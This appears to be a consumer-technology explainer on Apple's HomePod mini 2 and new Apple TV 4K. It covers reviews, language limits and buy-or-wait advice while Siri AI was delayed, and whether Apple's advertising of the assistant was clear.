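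Siri AI started in English, and Apple announced more languages on October 26. The language list in Apple's June overview is for Apple Intelligence as a whole, and Apple warns that some features may not support every language on it. The list includes English, Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Norwegian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish, Turkish, Vietnamese, Japanese, Korean and two written forms of Chinese.

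Language support is further behind on the HomePod mini 2, which starts with English only. Some families may be able to use Siri AI in their own language on a phone but not on the speaker.

Language requirements can also be a problem for bilingual households. Apple Intelligence requires an iPhone's device language and Siri language to match, and a HomePod can recognize someone's voice only if their iPhone is set to the same language as the HomePod. Someone who keeps their iPhone in Spanish would probably have to switch the whole phone to English before a HomePod set to English could find a song in their messages.

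## Was it worth buying the devices before Siri AI arrived?

Waiting mostly made sense for people who already owned a HomePod mini. A first-time buyer who wanted a small speaker for music and smart home commands had less reason to wait, because the HomePod mini 2 does those jobs with Siri Classic. The Apple TV 4K very probably had Siri AI from the first day, so its buyers instead had to decide whether a new box was worth $299 when the 2021 and 2022 models get the same assistant free.

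### Does the HomePod mini 2 sound better than the original?

Reviewers disagree. Three days after the speaker went on sale, Hardy (2026) called it a worthwhile upgrade in *HomePod mini 2 offers a big step up from the original*, reporting richer bass, better sound and faster performance.

Jewiss reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month later. Jewiss had kept original HomePod minis in the kitchen and bedroom since the 2020 launch, and replaced both with the new model for a few weeks. The driver, passive radiators and waveguide (the part that spreads the sound around the speaker) are the same as in 2020, and Jewiss warned that anyone upgrading for better audio would be disappointed.

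Jewiss knew the old speakers well and tried the new ones in the same two rooms, so the comparison is useful. But speakers with identical parts can still sound different, because software controls how much bass the driver gets at each volume. A driver this small distorts if it plays deep notes too loudly. The S10 could run a better version of that software and get more bass from the same driver.

Listening impressions can mislead too. People hear low notes less well at low volume, so a speaker that plays slightly louder also seems to have more bass. Moving a speaker closer to a wall or into a corner actually increases the bass. In a fair test, both generations would play from the same spot at the same measured volume, and the listener wouldn't know which was playing.

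Apple's wording suggests that the difference in sound is small, since companies usually mention an obvious improvement. MacRumors (2026) reported on November 4 that a few early reviewers had heard an improvement, but it also noted that Apple's press release promised "rich sound" and "advanced computational audio" without explicitly saying that the new model sounded better than the old one.

### Speed and other changes

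Hardy found the new speaker faster, which is believable given how much newer the S10 is than the S5. It's less clear how often an owner would notice, because the speaker has no screen or apps to open, and part of the delay after a spoken request comes from the network and Apple's servers.

The upgrades Jewiss used were Wi-Fi 6E, which replaces the original's much older Wi-Fi 4, and wider support for playing sound from other Apple devices. Jewiss found both much more useful than Sound Glow. Setup took less than five minutes. Jewiss's main complaint about the design was the power cable, which is permanently attached and was far too long for the kitchen counter.

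Other reviewers were lukewarm. Steele called the speaker "necessary, but underwhelming" and considered the S10 its most notable upgrade, though the chip was supposed to power an assistant that hadn't arrived. AppleInsider's *Hands on* (2026) described some promise but concluded there was "just not enough here yet". TechRadar's *I saw the HomePod mini 2 in action*, a report from the launch, named the glowing lights as the coolest upgrade, but only because Siri AI was missing.

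Many users seem to have minded the price more than the missing assistant. Stinson (2026), in *The Big Problem With Apple's HomePod Mini 2 Isn't Siri*, described pushback against the $149 speaker that had little to do with Siri, so the software update won't resolve it.

### The $299 Apple TV against an older box

Reviewers liked the new Apple TV 4K but objected to its price. Steele (2026), in *Apple TV 4K (4th gen) review*, called it the best premium streaming box but said the higher price made it harder to recommend. AppleInsider described the price as "eye-watering" and hard to justify. TechRadar's reviewer found Siri AI inconsistent and said it was "very, very far from justifying" the cost.

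The most useful test for owners of an older box is What Hi-Fi?'s *I've tested Apple's new Apple TV 4K against the previous model*. It found the picture and sound upgrades subtle, but still called the new model the best video streamer on sale. Subtle upgrades would be expected, since both boxes play 4K video and the streaming service determines how much detail they receive.

Hardy made the best case for paying $299, which rests on speed, a smarter Siri and better sound. It's a weaker case for someone who owns the 2021 or 2022 model:

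- **Speed** is a real gain, but the 2022 box already has a fast phone chip.
- **The smarter Siri** came to the older boxes free on November 13, the day the new one went on sale.
- **Better sound** presumably means the four-speaker system, because the box has no speakers of its own. Four HomePod mini 2 speakers cost another $596.

Hands-free control is the other real gain, and it may matter most to someone who often loses the remote. Any HomePod near the television is already a partial substitute, since it can take spoken requests to play something on the Apple TV.

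The case for buying the new Apple TV is stronger for owners of the 2015 Apple TV HD or the first Apple TV 4K, which will never get Siri AI, though they could instead look for a used or leftover 2022 model, which runs the same assistant. Jewiss, who reviewed both new devices, called the new Apple TV a modest upgrade and a harder sell to people who already had one.

On the day of the announcement, Tsai wrote that anyone who needed an Apple TV should probably buy it then, because Apple updates it so rarely. But Tsai was fed up with the Apple TV's failed playback, repeated logins and reboots, and was thinking of trying a $40 Amazon Fire TV Stick instead, even if its privacy was worse. Seven sticks at that price would cost less than one new Apple TV.

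### Buy at once or wait?

The best argument for buying the HomePod mini 2 in October or November was that everything except Siri AI already worked, and it would arrive later as a software update. Someone without a smart speaker got a month or more of music and home control by not waiting. Jewiss also thought the speaker was a better buy for newcomers than for existing owners.

Four-speaker surround sound was a good reason to buy both devices early. It doesn't depend on Siri AI, and no older Apple TV supports it.

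MacRumors says on its product page that "now is the best time to buy" the speaker because it is brand new, which is advice about product cycles. Apple took six years to replace the original, so a buyer needn't worry that it will replace the HomePod mini 2 next spring. But that would still be true in January, when a buyer might also be able to read reviews of Siri AI on the speaker.

The main reason to wait was that Apple refused to give a date for Siri AI. MacRumors' *Apple Says HomePod Mini 2 Won't Support Siri AI Right Away* (2026) quotes Apple's two phrases, "available later" and "future software update". Neither committed Apple to delivering the assistant before Christmas, or even before the following summer. Apple had also missed its earlier targets for the new Siri by well over a year. After the Apple TV reviews appeared on November 12, buyers also had reason to doubt that the assistant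 would be very good when it came.

The first buyers had to decide whether to return the speaker before they could try Siri AI on it. Apple's standard return period in the US is 14 days, so someone who bought a speaker in a shop on October 30 had until November 13. Developers couldn't try Siri AI on it until 17 days later. In recent years Apple has extended the deadline into January for purchases made in November and December. If it does so again, and the finished update arrives in December as expected, a Christmas buyer should be able to try Siri AI and still return the speaker.

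Owners of an original HomePod mini lost almost nothing by waiting. The old and new speakers both ran Siri Classic before the update, so buying early would have meant paying $149 for the same assistant and, at best, slightly better sound.

| Buyer | Cost | What they got before Siri AI reached the speaker | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no smart speaker, wants music and home control | $149 | A good small speaker with Siri Classic | Buy, if the price seems fair without Siri AI |
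| Owns an original HomePod mini | $149 for each speaker | Better Wi-Fi, Mac speaker support, perhaps better sound | Wait for reviews of Siri AI on the speaker |
| Wants four-speaker surround sound | $895 with four HomePod mini 2 speakers | The full surround system | Buy |
| Owns a 2021 or 2022 Apple TV 4K | $299 | More speed and hands-free control | Keep the old box and update it |
| Owns a 2015 or 2017 Apple TV | $299 | Siri AI on the television, and a much faster box | Buy, or find a used 2022 model |

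Buyers who cared most about the assistant could also get a speaker with a conversational one sooner, and for less, from Amazon or Google. Amazon announced its Echo Dot Max at $99.99 in September 2025, and Google announced its Home Speaker at the same price the next day, each $49 less than a HomePod mini 2. Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home can both hold a conversation and answer follow-up questions, which Siri Classic can't do in any comparable way. The assistants can add to the cost, however. Amazon includes Alexa+ with a Prime membership in the US and otherwise set its price at $19.99 a month, while Google put Gemini Live, its most free-flowing conversation mode, in a subscription that starts at $10 a month. Neither speaker can search an iPhone owner's messages, as Siri AI is meant to, or join Apple's surround system, but those were fairly small drawbacks for someone who just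 wanted to talk to a speaker in November 2026.

### Was Apple's advertising clear?

Apple told buyers that Siri AI would come to the HomePod mini 2 later, but the rest of its press release reads as if the assistant were already there. In the copy published by MacDailyNews, Apple announces a speaker "featuring Siri AI" in the first sentence, then says in the second that Siri AI is "coming to HomePod mini 2 in a future software update".

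Christoffel called Siri AI a "major tentpole feature" of the announcement and said the delay was in the fine print. That is a little harsh, since the press release mentions the delay in its second sentence, which few readers will miss. But the release then describes Siri AI in the present tense. According to one heading, Siri AI "Transforms the HomePod mini Experience", and a photo caption lists it among the speaker's features. Kaiann Drance, an Apple vice president, says that with Siri AI the speaker "understands you better than ever". Someone who saw only the caption or the quotation could reasonably have expected the assistant on October 30.

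Some press coverage had the same problem. The headline of TechSpot's *Apple unveils HomePod mini 2 with Siri AI* (2026) doesn't indicate a delay, although the article's summary calls support for the assistant "impending".

Apple's release for the Apple TV 4K is headlined "supercharged by Siri AI" and also uses the present tense, which was very probably accurate in this case. The release is less clear about what the buyer needs. It says Siri AI can use personal context with an iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence, which suggests that everything else works without one. But according to the setup rules Charlton describes, the home owner needs a suitable iPhone or iPad to use Siri AI on the Apple TV at all.

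The release's first description of Siri AI has a footnote. Even if the footnote states that rule, the main text is still misleading. The paragraph that introduces Siri AI's features also doesn't mention that the assistant is in beta.

### The trouble over "available now"

Apple had already faced a dispute over advertising Siri features before they were ready. In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, a US industry body that reviews advertisements, published its findings on how Apple had promoted Apple Intelligence with the iPhone 16. Apple's website had put "Available Now" above a list of features. Some of them came out months after the phone, and others, including the more personal Siri, still hadn't come out.

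Apple had explained the timing in footnotes and small print, but the division decided these disclosures weren't clear enough or close enough to the claim. It recommended that Apple change or drop "Available Now". Apple disagreed with some of the findings but said it would follow the recommendations. It also stopped using a commercial in which the actor Bella Ramsey asks the new Siri for the name of someone they had met at a café.

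The division runs a self-regulation system, so it can't fine companies or order refunds. Buyers who wanted money had to go to court. In March 2025, Peter Landsheft filed a proposed class action in federal court in San Jose, California, on behalf of people who had bought devices advertised with Apple Intelligence. He accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition, and alleged that people had bought iPhones, or paid more for them, because of features that didn't exist at the time.

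The first iPhone 16 buyers waited almost two years for Siri AI, which reached their phones with iOS 27 in September 2026. That is a long time in the life of a phone. Tech2, a technology site, wrote that people who bought the iPhone 16 because of Apple's promises "never got the advertised Siri", but this is no longer true.

Apple was more careful with the HomePod mini 2. It disclosed the delay on the day it began taking orders, and its press release put the warning right after the claim instead of in a distant footnote. This addresses much of the division's criticism. A buyer who read the first two sentences of the release would probably struggle to argue that Apple had hidden the delay, though one who saw only a caption would have a better argument.

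After missing its 2024 deadline for the new Siri, Apple gave no deadline for the speaker. That makes its promise harder to break, but also less useful to someone deciding when to buy.

Buyers also took a smaller risk in 2026 than when the iPhone 16 went on sale, when nobody outside Apple could try the more personal Siri. By October 30, 2026, Siri AI had been available on iPhones for more than six weeks, so many people could test it on their own phone before paying $149 for a speaker that would get it later.
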